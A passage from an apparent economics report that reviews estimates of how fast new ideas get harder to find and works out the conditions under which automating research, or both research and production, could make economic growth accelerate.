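
The reply is much stronger for a fast transition than for a slow one. If cheap machine workers raised growth to 30% immediately, output would grow a thousandfold in 26 years, and energy might not run short until explosive growth had lasted for decades. But in the example where A starts at one third and rises by 1% a year, with no fixed input, output grows about a billionfold before growth reaches 30%. Output passes 5,000 times its starting level after about 90 years, when growth is only around 16%. Unless the energy needed per unit of output had fallen a great deal by then, that economy would be using all the available sunlight before its growth became explosive.

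## How quickly new ideas get harder to find: the estimates

Several of the figures so far, such as the 430-year wait for explosive growth, assume that the returns to research, r, are 1/3. Economists can roughly estimate r by dividing the growth rate of technology by that of research effort. Between 1948 and 2014, US productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, which gives r = 0.27. It is harder to decide what to count as research and what to count as technology.

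### The US economy since the 1930s

The best-known estimate comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They tested the assumption, common in growth models, that a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant rate. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. If the assumption holds, research productivity should stay constant.

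"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures technological progress by growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth left after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour. It bases its measure of research effort on US investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development (R&D) but also includes software, books, music and films. Dividing this spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

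The 2017 working-paper version of "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom, Jones and colleagues) estimates that US research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while productivity growth slowed somewhat. Research productivity, meaning growth per unit of research effort, therefore fell by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year. At that rate it halves every 13 years, so the United States has to double its research effort that often to keep growth steady.

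β follows from this decline. If λ is 1, research productivity is proportional to A^(−β), so

β = (yearly decline in research productivity) / (yearly growth of A)

With a decline of about 5% and productivity growth of about 1.5%, β is a little over 3. The estimate is 3.4 in the working paper and 3.1 in the published version, so r is 0.29 or 0.32, respectively.

Other ways of converting dollars into researchers give a somewhat higher r. College graduates may be less highly selected for ability than they were in the 1930s, in which case the pay of a graduate of constant ability has risen faster than the average. Adding one percentage point a year to wage growth to allow for this lowers β to 2.5 in the paper's online appendix (2019). Dividing by GDP per person instead of graduate earnings gives 2.6, and both values imply an r of about 0.4. Boeing and Hünermund (2020), in *A Global Decline in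 Research Productivity?*, also found declining research productivity outside the United States, in three decades of company data from China and Germany.

Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 partly because their measure already gives less weight to less talented researchers, who earn less. They also expect a gradual expansion of research to cause less duplication than a sudden one. The choice has little effect on r, because a lower λ reduces the estimate of β almost in proportion.

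### Chips, crops and companies

Research productivity could fall for the economy as a whole without falling for any single product. If the number of products grows as fast as the number of researchers, each product keeps the same number of researchers and improves at the same rate as before. Bloom and colleagues therefore also measured research productivity for particular technologies and for publicly traded companies. In the table, r is 1/β, since λ is 1.

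| What improves | Period | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 3.8 to 6.3 | 0.16 to 0.26 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −0.9 to 2.5 | 0.4 at the upper end of β |
| Companies' sales, market value or employment | Three decades | 0.9 to 1.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 |

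Research productivity in semiconductors fell by 6.8% a year, faster than in the whole economy, even though r is about fifteen times as high there. Each percentage gain in the number of transistors on a chip made the next one only slightly harder to achieve, but the number grew by 35% a year, so the difficulty still built up. By 2014, keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971.

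That factor of 18 depends on whose research is counted. Across reasonable definitions of the industry, it ranges from 8 to 26, which gives values of r from 7.3 down to 4.6. Counting Intel alone gives a factor of 347 and an r of 2.6, because Intel was a small newcomer in 1971 with 0.4% of the industry's research spending. Narrow measures of research often start from a low base like this, so they grow faster than broad ones and make r look smaller.

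Corn shows the same problem. An OECD essay on the dispute notes that total US agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while corn yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels an acre each year. Yields went from roughly 100 bushels to 150, so their growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1% a year. Ideas got harder to find by Bloom and colleagues' definition, because the same research produced a smaller percentage gain, but others would say they didn't, because it added the same number of bushels. Both descriptions fit the equation with β = 1, where constant research produces a constant absolute gain. The table's estimates of 4.5 to 7.2 are far higher, but they use spending on improving and protecting corn in particular, which grew.

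### What A measures

The r of 5 for semiconductors isn't comparable with the r of 1/3 for the United States, because a 1% rise in the number of transistors on a chip doesn't make the economy 1% more productive. If B = A^x is another measure of the same technology, then r for B is x times r for A, and β for B is β for A divided by x. When Bloom and colleagues measured the productivity of chip manufacturers instead of transistor counts, in their appendix, they estimated β at about 0.3, so r was a little over 3.

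The same conversion matters for the whole economy, because some growth models define A as total productivity and others let it multiply labour alone. Bloom and colleagues' theory section does the latter:

Y = K^κ · (A·L)^(1−κ)

The estimate of r = 0.32 comes from data on total productivity. If κ is 0.4, a 1% rise in labour-augmenting technology raises output by only 0.6%, so labour-augmenting technology must have grown faster than total productivity over the same period. To convert the estimate to labour-augmenting terms, r is divided by 0.6, which raises it from 0.32 to 0.53 and lowers β from 3.1 to 1.9. The A in Y = A · F(K, L)^a · W^(1−a) is total productivity, so 0.32 is the right value there. Using 0.32 in a model with labour-augmenting technology understates the returns to research.

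A smaller correction goes the other way. Bloom and colleagues measure research equipment, such as a microscope, by the number of researchers its price could have hired. Since wages rise over time, this understates how fast laboratory equipment has grown. If laboratories use capital and labour in the same proportions as the rest of the economy, and wages keep pace with technology as they do in steady growth, β rises by κ/(1 − κ), or 0.67. This raises β to about 3.8 and lowers r to 0.27.

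### Fewer good ideas, or something else?

Research productivity may have declined partly because researchers became less able on average. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that the people best suited to research entered it first, so average ability fell as the profession expanded. Using earnings data and a model in which workers choose between research and other jobs, they estimated that the fall was substantial. Allowing for it raises r to about 3/5, nearly twice Bloom and colleagues' figure. An r of 3/5 implies that effective research input grew by about 2.4% a year instead of 5.15%.

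Weighting researchers by pay should, in principle, already have captured much of the fall in average ability as more people are hired, so the size of the correction depends heavily on how well earnings reflect research ability. If Ekerdt and Wu are right, though, their figure is the better one for automated research, because copies of an AI system are equally able and adding more would not lower the average.

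Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, object that productivity growth is a poor measure of ideas. They matched patents to census records for all US companies with employees and found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D had risen since 1977. A company that raised its R&D spending by 10% obtained about 2.6% more patents in the late 1970s and 4.8% more by the mid-2010s. The link between a company's patents and its growth in sales per worker did not weaken. The decline was in the growth that companies' own patents did not account for. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, also concluded from census data that ideas are not getting harder to find.

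Patents cover only some ideas. Fort and colleagues suggest that a company's patents may also benefit other companies less than they used to, which could be one reason growth has slowed. A forecast of output depends on every step from research to productivity, so their results do not directly raise r. They do make it less certain that β is a fixed property of discovery. If regulation or market structure caused part of the slowdown, research productivity need not keep falling as technology advances.

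Much longer stretches of history suggest a higher r. David Roodman, in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), fitted a growth model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. In his fit, the growth rate is roughly proportional to output to the power 0.55, so that each doubling of output raises growth by about 46%. To translate this into r, suppose that population and capital keep pace with output, as in the era when more food meant more people, and that research input keeps pace with population. Y is then proportional to A^(1/(1−a)), and

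growth rate is proportional to Y^(λ − β(1−a))

If land's share (1 − a) was one third and λ is 1, an exponent of 0.55 requires β = 1.35, so r is 0.74. If λ is 0.75 instead, r is 1.25. Jones's *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (2001) uses a similar model, in which growth can accelerate only if r exceeds land's share.

The historical and modern estimates of r differ partly because the ancient output figures are largely guesswork. Another reason is that the historical calculation treats everyone as a potential inventor, whereas modern estimates count spending on organised research. Organised research was tiny a century ago, and some of its growth replaced tinkering that nobody recorded. To that extent, measured effort has grown faster than actual effort, and the modern estimate of r is too low.

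### Software

Software offers cleaner measurements, because programmers can test how much less computing a new program needs to match an old one. The best data in *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) were for Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. The paper measured research input by the number of tests completed each day on the project's shared testing platform. From 2013 to 2024, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of daily tests grew by 23% a year.

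Dividing Stockfish's efficiency growth by its growth in testing gives r = 2.4, but this method works only if progress has settled at its long-run rate, and Stockfish's was well above it. Erdil and colleagues fitted the research equation to the full series, with random jumps to allow for events such as the engine's adoption of neural networks in 2020, and found λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and r = 0.83. With r at 0.83, testing that grows by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. This estimate of r is better than the one from simple division, but its standard error is 0.15, so it doesn't establish that r is below 1.

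For other kinds of software, they had only an average rate of progress for each field, and they measured research input by the number of people publishing papers. They combined each rate with a deliberately vague starting assumption about r, centred on 1.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
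| Logic-puzzle solvers (SAT) | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

These ranges are wide, and they don't include the possibility that the model is wrong. The two-year doubling time for SAT solvers, for instance, comes from combining another paper's remark that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware. Counting authors also leaves out growth in the computing available for experiments. If that growth caused part of the progress, r is lower than the table's estimates.

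This omission is part of a dispute over AI software. Daniel Eth and Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), think the evidence favours accelerating progress once AI does AI research. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), think existing data are too limited to settle the question. Even if r is above 1 for software, that would not mean it is above 1 for the whole economy, because A here measures the computing saved, not the value of what the computer does.

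### Why r is easier to estimate than λ or β

US research effort and productivity both grew fairly smoothly, so their separate effects are almost impossible to tell apart. Steady growth at the US rates requires only that λ × 5.15% = β × 1.41%. This holds when λ is 1 and β is 3.65, but also when λ is 0.5 and β is 1.83. The second pair means more crowding but a slower rise in difficulty, and both pairs give an r of 0.27.

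Erdil and colleagues show that the US data can do little to separate λ from β. The logarithms of the two series have a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of data contain about as much information on λ and β individually as three independent observations. Their best fit has β at 5.4 (standard error 2.5) and λ at 1.3 (standard error 0.8). The estimate of r is much tighter, at 0.25 (standard error 0.06), provided λ is positive.

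That proviso is serious because the tests could not reject λ = 0, which would mean that research effort had no effect on US productivity. Few economists believe that, but their belief has to rest on other evidence. For Stockfish, where testing and progress moved less closely together, the same test does reject λ = 0.

The distinction between λ and β matters little while research input grows gradually, but automation could make that input jump suddenly. If it rose a thousandfold, the rate of discovery would at first rise a thousandfold with λ = 1 but only 32-fold with λ = 0.5. An estimate of r from past data is therefore not enough to predict how quickly discovery would respond.

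In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, goes further and doubts that λ is constant. If λ is fixed and positive, enough researchers can make technology advance at any speed. But no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to design, install and test changes, and some of these steps must wait for others. Trammell therefore proposes a ceiling on how much research can usefully go on at once. The ceiling rises with better tools, such as simulators that let engineers test many designs together or software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

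A simple version makes the ceiling proportional to A^γ. Once research input exceeds it, the ceiling takes the place of R in the research equation, and

g_A is proportional to A^(λγ − β)

If γ is larger than β/λ = 1/r, technology still accelerates, though more slowly than it would without a ceiling. If γ equals 1/r, technology grows at a constant rate however many machine researchers there are. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit in the past. If so, the ceiling has risen at least as fast as research input, which grew roughly in proportion to A^(1/r). Past growth is therefore consistent with a γ equal to 1/r or much higher, and a high r is not enough to show that automated research would accelerate.

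Machine researchers might greatly raise the ceiling when they first arrive, because they can share code and start work with identical knowledge, but Trammell argues that even a large increase would leave a ceiling. He suggests giving AI teams of different sizes the same research problem for a fixed time, to see at what size extra agents start to duplicate one another's work. Fixing the time would help separate the effect of crowding from the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which historical data cannot do.

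### Does falling research productivity rule out explosive growth?

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues that these findings severely undercut forecasts of explosive growth. The foundation, a US think tank, expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but not to sustain 30% a year. It reasons that if research productivity halves every 13 years, a loop in which research funds more research should weaken over time. Erdil and Besiroglu had answered this kind of objection by arguing that an r of 0.32 is enough for hyperbolic growth as long as investment can increase most of the other inputs. The foundation counters that r will fall as AI researchers become abundant, and expects it to trend towards zero without a major technological breakthrough. It compares AI workers with migrant workers in Qatar, whose pay is low because their supply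 is nearly unlimited.

How much falling research productivity matters depends on what machines have taken over. If they do all the work in goods production and fixed inputs don't matter, the economy can grow without new ideas, so the decline only slows the acceleration. If a fixed input does matter, the decline is a much stronger objection to explosive growth, because long-run growth is then a multiple of g_A, the growth rate of technology.

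The objection is strongest when machines do research but people still make the goods. The loop then depends mainly on each discovery making further discoveries affordable, and an r of 1/3 is too low for the loop to keep accelerating. When machines do both, capital supplies most of the feedback, and r only needs to exceed the small share of fixed inputs. The past fall in research productivity is then not enough to support the objection, because an r of 0.32 already includes it, so the foundation needs its further claim that r itself will drop.

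The evidence for that claim is weak. In the Qatari comparison, the number of workers rises while other inputs do not, but an automated economy could build equipment along with machine workers. There is also no clear sign in the US data that r is falling. Research effort rose 1.7-fold between the 1980s and the 2000s while productivity growth held steady, although two decades is a short test. Trammell's ceiling is a better reason to expect lower returns from a sudden large increase in researchers, but tools that raise the ceiling would reduce this effect.

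The foundation also cites Thomas Philippon's finding that US productivity has risen by roughly constant absolute amounts, with one break in 130 years, around 1930. If technology gained the same amount every year regardless of research effort, λ would be 0 and β would be 1, so r would be 0 and automating research would not speed up technological progress. Erdil and colleagues could not reject this possibility with the US data, and it would be a more damaging objection than falling research productivity.

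### The estimates side by side

Each r in the table uses its own domain's measure of technology, so the figures for chips, crops and software are not directly comparable with those for the whole economy.

| Domain | r | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930s–2015 | 0.32 | Bloom and colleagues: fall in research productivity, with λ = 1 | Organised research may grow faster than actual effort |
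| US economy, 1948–2014 | 0.25 | Erdil and colleagues: research equation fitted to yearly data | Cannot reject λ = 0 |
| US economy, adjusted for researchers' ability | About 0.6 | Ekerdt and Wu: model of who enters research | Infers ability from earnings |
| World economy since 10,000 BCE | 0.7 to 1.3 | Roodman's growth curve, with land's share at one third and λ between 0.75 and 1 | Ancient output is largely guesswork |
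| Transistors per chip | 5 (2.6 to 7.3) | Bloom and colleagues: fall in research productivity | Transistor counts are not economic value |
| Corn, soybean and wheat yields | 0.14 to 0.27 | Bloom and colleagues: same method | Depends on which farm research counts |
| Listed US companies | 0.6 to 1.1 | Bloom and colleagues: same method, using sales, market value or employment | Companies grow for reasons other than ideas |
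| Chess engine | 0.83 | Erdil and colleagues: research equation fitted to frequent data | One program; promising results may have attracted more testing |
| Four other software fields | 1.1 to 3.5 | Erdil and colleagues: one rate of progress per field plus a starting assumption | Leaves out computing used for experiments |

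## Automating idea discovery alone

AI may be able to do research before it can do everything else. Researchers and AI models both produce information, whereas most other work also involves moving physical objects. Trammell and Korinek cite a 2024 study that ranked scientists and researchers first among 11 occupational groups in exposure to language models.

Suppose machines do all the research while goods production still needs people. Better technology raises output, people invest part of the extra output in research machines, and those machines improve technology further. Growth keeps accelerating only if each round of this loop brings a bigger gain than the last.

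### How strong the loop has to be

In goods production σ is below 1, so labour is the bottleneck and L takes the place of F(K, L). With a constant workforce and fixed land, output is proportional to A. Capital keeps pace with output in the long run, so K is proportional to A too. In research σ is above 1, so K takes the place of F(K, L), and research input becomes K^b · W^(1−b), which is proportional to A^b. The research equation is then

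g_A is proportional to A^(λb − β)

Growth is hyperbolic if λb is greater than β. Dividing both sides by β gives the condition

b·r > 1

If b is 0.95, r has to exceed 1.05, about three times the usual estimate of 1/3 for the US economy.

Davidson also derives the condition for a more favourable case, in which σ in goods production is exactly 1. Economists call this a Cobb–Douglas function. Because extra capital now raises output too, K is again proportional to A^(1/(1−κ)) in the long run, where κ is capital's share, and the condition becomes

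b·r > 1 − κ

With κ at 0.4, r has to exceed 0.63. The table follows a 1% improvement in technology once round the loop.

| | Labour limits goods production | Cobb–Douglas, κ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra capital | 1% | 1.67% |
| Further gain in technology if r = 1/3 | 0.32% | 0.53% |
| Further gain in technology if r = 3/5 | 0.57% | 0.95% |
| r needed for hyperbolic growth | 1.05 | 0.63 |

With r = 1/3, the loop fades in both cases. When labour limits goods production, the original 1% leads to another 0.32%, then 0.1%, and so on, totalling about 1.5%. With this r, the Cobb–Douglas case would pass its test only if capital's share of goods production rose from 40% to 68%.

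An r of 3/5, Ekerdt and Wu's estimate after adjusting for researchers' ability, is close to the threshold of the Cobb–Douglas test. Each round is 95% as large as the one before, so the original 1% eventually becomes about 20%. Growth still slows, but with λ at 1 the growth rate falls by only about 6% each time technology doubles. Raising κ from 0.4 to 0.43 would stop the slowdown. This close to the threshold, whether r passes the test makes little practical difference for a long time.

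The Cobb–Douglas threshold may apply even if σ is below 1, because technology may multiply labour alone. That would explain why capital's share has stayed roughly constant for so long. Extra machines would then remain useful, because each worker would effectively count for more. In labour-augmenting terms, an r of 1/3 becomes 0.56. Multiplying by b gives 0.53, which is closer to 1 than 0.32 is, but still well below it.

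### Growth when the loop is too weak

If the loop fades, long-run growth depends on population again, though automation makes each additional worker count for more. More workers produce more goods, including research machines. Leaving fixed inputs out, technology grows in the long run at

g_A = r / (1 − r) × population growth

compared with r times population growth when people do the research. With r = 1/3, as Trammell and Korinek calculate, the rate rises from one third of population growth to one half. If population grows by 1% a year, income per person grows by 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%. In the Cobb–Douglas case, it grows by 1.25% instead of 0.56%.

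All these rates are below the usual US rate of 2% a year, so growth could be slower than today's even with fully automated research. If population stopped growing, technology would advance ever more slowly. With λ = 1 and β = 3, it would rise as the square root of time, compared with the cube root if research were done by a fixed number of humans.

Growth could be much faster on the way there. The number of human researchers can rise only gradually, but an economy that has just automated research can quickly move a large amount of capital into it. The next table shows how much technology improves in the year after research input jumps, if that input then grows in proportion to output. In every column, labour limits goods production, the workforce is constant, r is 1/3, and technology was improving by 1% a year before the jump.

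| Years after automation | People do the research | 10-fold jump, λ = 1 | 100-fold jump, λ = 1 | 100-fold jump, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 73% | 10% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 8.0% | 29% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 4.9% | 8.7% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| 50 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| Technology after 50 years | 1.4 times | 3.3 times | 10 times | 6 times |

Output grows at the same rate as technology here. Even a hundredfold jump without any crowding produces explosive growth for only about a year. That figure is too high because the calculation assumes that new research machines appear as soon as output rises. With more crowding, the surge is lower but lasts longer. In the long run, both hundredfold jumps make technology ten times higher than it would have been without the jump.

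### How many virtual researchers there could be

The size of the jump depends mostly on computing power. Trammell and Korinek think the Nvidia chips of early 2026 could support 10 million machine workers, which is about the number of human researchers in the world. Their estimate leaves out other companies' chips.

Counting chips from every maker gives a larger figure. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* that companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, which is Carlsmith's figure for the brain, so the running chips could support about 16 million virtual researchers. Erdil and Besiroglu's more generous rate of 1.6 workers per chip would raise the total to 26 million.

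The stock tripled in 2025, so about 11 million of the 16 million were new that year. Juniewicz and You (2026) find in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If installations grew at the same pace, they added about 27 million in 2026, bringing the stock to around 43 million by the end of the year. If the stock instead followed the longer trend in Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, which is 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022, it would have reached 53 million.

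The number of AI agents these chips can run may be growing even faster. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compares a 4.6-fold increase in the capacity to run agents with a 2.6-fold increase in raw computing power.

If a quarter of 43 million virtual workers did research, they would roughly double the world's research workforce. Increasing that workforce a hundredfold would take about a billion virtual researchers. If the number of virtual workers doubled every nine months, it would reach a billion in about three and a half years, although many of them would be doing other work. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, rather than the rate assumed here, the estimate of 43 million is ten times too high.

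Chips cannot outgrow the rest of the economy forever while people still have to help build them and the power stations that run them, but there is room for a large increase first. US spending on information-processing equipment was about $0.5 trillion in 2024, less than 2% of output, so a tenfold rise would take it only to about 17%. Laboratories also need instruments, materials and time for experiments, and a shortage of any of these would make the surge smaller than the number of chips alone would allow.

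### Whether machines would be better researchers

All the estimates of r come from research by people. Machines might have a higher r, either because their productivity falls less when more of them work at once (a higher λ) or because it falls less as ideas get harder to find (a lower β).

The argument about crowding is that human researchers have separate brains, which exchange information slowly. A larger research budget can only add more brains, whereas with machines it can buy a larger system whose parts are closely connected. Trammell and Korinek compare human researchers to a population scattered over separate farmsteads, and machines to one that can gather in cities and laboratories. They note that AI has benefited from chips that run many calculations in parallel, as well as from more computing power overall.

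The required increase in λ depends on λ's value for human researchers, which the US data cannot determine. The table assumes that machines change λ but not β.

| λ for human researchers | β if r = 1/3 | λ machines need if labour limits goods | λ machines need, Cobb–Douglas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

If human researchers don't crowd one another, the requirement is implausible, because a λ of 3.2 means that doubling research input makes discovery about nine times as fast. But if human λ is 0.5, a machine research system would pass the Cobb–Douglas test just by avoiding crowding, and if human λ is 0.25, it would pass both tests. The case for hyperbolic growth from automating research alone is therefore strongest if crowding wastes much of today's research effort.

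Another advantage of AI is that the best model can be copied, which is why Ekerdt and Wu's r of 3/5 may suit machines better than 1/3. But 3/5 still fails the test when labour limits goods production, so the copying argument is not enough without one of the others.

β might fall as well. If inventors make progress by combining existing ideas, ideas may be getting harder to find partly because a human brain can consider only a few at once. Large AI models could search wider combinations, and growing models could keep widening the search.

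But companies might not use that ability. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that choose how far apart the ideas they combine should be. Distant combinations fail more often but bring bigger advances, and each success earns a monopoly that lasts until the next innovation replaces it. AI makes distant combinations relatively easier, but it also speeds up everyone's research, so monopolies end sooner. As AI takes over more research tasks, firms may at first become more ambitious and then, past some point, turn to incremental improvements. Knowledge can still grow faster overall, because innovations arrive more often. Firms in the model become less ambitious as automation advances only if bold discoveries are assumed to open more opportunities for rivals than modest ones do.

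Scientists who use AI today show signs of this narrowing. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study of papers published from 1980 to 2025, in which scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics shrank by nearly 5%. They also cite contrary evidence that, after the AI system AlphaFold2 predicted the shapes of proteins, basic research shifted towards proteins whose structure had been unknown. Neither finding measures λ or β, but the first is a reason to doubt that a billion copies of one excellent researcher would be a billion times as useful as one.

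### Ideas that need experience

Some discoveries depend on information that only real activity produces, such as how a drug affects patients or how a machine wears out in a factory. Economists call this learning by doing. If research needs such information and more thinking can't easily replace it, even a huge number of brilliant virtual researchers would eventually run short of it. Trammell and Korinek suggest that AI may already show this pattern. Language models improved rapidly after developers found ways to exploit the text on the internet, and the next advances may require data on what people learn at work.

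This objection limits the surge more than it weakens the basic loop. If the economy generates experience in proportion to its output, and experience is the bottleneck, then research input is proportional to output, as in the loop derived above, and the threshold for r is about the same. But research input can no longer jump a hundredfold when chips become plentiful, because output cannot jump that much. Cheaper chips and better software would also stop helping once there were enough virtual researchers to use all the available experience. A very high r for chips or software, which is the subject of a separate argument, would then be weak evidence about the economy as a whole.

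### Simulations that keep human researchers

Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, are more sceptical. They simulated three ways AI could help discovery and found that growth would explode only under "very specific and perhaps unlikely" combinations of parameters.

Their most informative model has two kinds of technology, AI and general technology, which covers everything else. Progress in each multiplies the effective number of researchers working on the other. If λ is 0.8 in both fields, β is 3.1 for general technology and 0.4 for AI, and the population grows 1% a year, general technology eventually grows at a steady 1.6% a year and AI at 5.2%. In their scenarios, growth explodes only when ideas become easier to find (β is negative) in at least one of the two fields.

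A negative β is sufficient in this model, but it isn't necessary. A 1% improvement in AI eventually raises general technology by its r, and that gain raises AI by AI's own r. If population is constant or growing, growth is therefore hyperbolic whenever

r for general technology × r for AI > 1

Almeida and colleagues' parameters give a product of 0.26 × 2, or 0.52. They took their values of β from Bloom and colleagues, using semiconductors to represent AI, but they used 0.4 for semiconductors, while Bloom and colleagues' published β for transistors per chip is 0.2. They also lowered λ from 1 to 0.8 without lowering β to match, which reduces r in both fields. Bloom and colleagues' own values of r give 0.32 × 5, or 1.6, which is well above the threshold for explosive growth. Measuring chip manufacturers' productivity instead of transistor counts gives about 1, and counting only Intel's research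 gives 0.83. The model is therefore near the threshold at plausible values, so it is a weak basis for calling an explosion unlikely.

The model also doesn't represent full automation. People remain in both research equations, so research input depends on population and doesn't rise with output. Almeida and colleagues left out AI that could replace all human labour because, in January 2024, they regarded it as science fiction. Their results are better evidence about AI as a tool for human scientists. When they fed US population projections into the model, AI technology grew explosively for around ten years and then slowed, which is another temporary surge. They report that technology declines by 1.6% a year when population shrinks by 1% a year, but their research equation cannot produce a negative growth rate, so technology would level off instead.

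*Will artificial intelligence cause an economic growth explosion?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site that summarises this work, adds that AI could make research less efficient, for example by giving scientists more routine work or filling the literature with results that nobody can reproduce. These problems arise in laboratories that mix people and machines, and it is unclear how many of the problems would remain once machines did all the research.

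### Why the case may not last

An economy that automates only research may soon automate production too, because machines that can do every production job are possible in principle and inventing them is a research problem. Trammell and Korinek therefore expect the acceleration to matter even if r is too low to sustain it. It would be temporary if humans kept doing the production work, but it could bring full automation sooner and so become permanent.

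In the earlier table, technology improves by 73% in the ten years after a tenfold jump in research input, which would take 55 years at 1% a year. If the problems in robotics needed 55 years of ordinary progress, automated researchers could solve them in about ten. A hundredfold jump with λ at 0.5 would produce 70 years of progress in the same decade.

The incentive to work on those problems would be strong, because wages rise with technology as long as labour limits production. But robots need physical testing, and some tests have to be run one after another, so robotics research may speed up less than research done entirely on computers. If replacing production workers required several centuries' worth of progress, the surge could fade before machines were able to do their work.

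## Automating both goods production and idea discovery

If machines can do every job in both sectors, capital takes the place of F(K, L) in both equations:

Y = A · K^a · W^(1−a)

g_A is proportional to (K^b · W^(1−b))^λ · A^(−β)

Automating both goods production and idea discovery creates two simultaneous feedback loops. Machines build more machines, and they also discover ideas that make every machine more productive. Together, the loops can overcome the obstacles that limit each one alone, at parameter values well within the range of estimates.

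### The condition for hyperbolic growth

Capital keeps pace with output in the long run and W never changes, so K is proportional to A·K^a. Dividing both sides by K^a leaves K^(1−a) proportional to A, or

K is proportional to A^(1/(1−a))

If a is 0.95, the exponent is 20, so a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises capital by 20%. The improvement first raises output by 1%, which allows 1% more machines. Those machines raise output by another 0.95%, which allows 0.95% more machines, and the series adds up to 20%. When labour limited goods production, the series stopped after the first 1%.

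Research input is proportional to K^b, and therefore to A^(b/(1−a)). Putting this into the research equation gives

g_A is proportional to A^(λb/(1−a) − β)

Growth is hyperbolic if the exponent is positive. Dividing by β and rearranging turns this into

b·r > 1 − a

The right-hand side is the fixed inputs' share of goods production. When machines did only the research, b·r had to exceed 1, or 0.6 in the Cobb–Douglas case.

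If goods production needs no fixed input, the right-hand side is zero and any positive b·r is enough, as Trammell and Korinek also find. Research input would then grow exponentially with the stock of machines, so technology would keep improving no matter how steeply ideas get harder to find. Better technology would also make the stock of machines grow faster.

### What the estimates imply

Suppose fixed inputs have the same share in both sectors, so that a = b. With r = 1/3, the condition holds if a is above 0.75, so fixed inputs could make up almost a quarter of both production and research without stopping the acceleration.

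| Fixed inputs' share in both sectors | r needed for hyperbolic growth | Further gain in technology from a 1% improvement, if r = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 6.3% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 3% |
| 23% (implied by Hanson's exponents) | 0.30 | 1.1% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 1% |
| 33% | 0.50 | 0.67% |

With a share of 5%, r has to exceed only about 0.053, roughly a sixth of the usual estimate for the US economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's lower estimate of 0.25 is also above this threshold, by more than three standard errors. The Foundation for American Innovation expects r to decline, but the decline would have to exceed four fifths to reverse the result. In the US data, the main threat to the result is the possibility that λ, and therefore r, is zero.

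The share of fixed inputs in production matters far more than their share in research. If fixed inputs made up half of research but still 5% of production, r would need to exceed 0.1. If they made up half of production and 5% of research, r would need to exceed 0.53.

Hyperbolic growth may not require machines to do all the research. If σ in research is exactly 1, capital's share in research takes the place of b. A share of 40% gives 0.4 × 1/3 = 0.13, which is still above 0.05, so fully automated production and partly automated research would be enough. This requires σ to be at least 1. If it is lower, human researchers become the bottleneck, and the result is the same as automating goods production alone.

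Davidson checks the condition with λ = 1, which reduces it to b/(1 − a) > β. He sets β to 3 and gets "9 > 3". The 9 is 0.9/0.1, so a and b must each be 0.9. But his report has "α + β = 0.9", where α and β are his symbols for a and b. If a and b added up to 0.9, at 0.45 each, the left-hand side would be 0.82 and the condition would fail. The printed line is almost certainly a slip, and the result is right for the values he evidently used.

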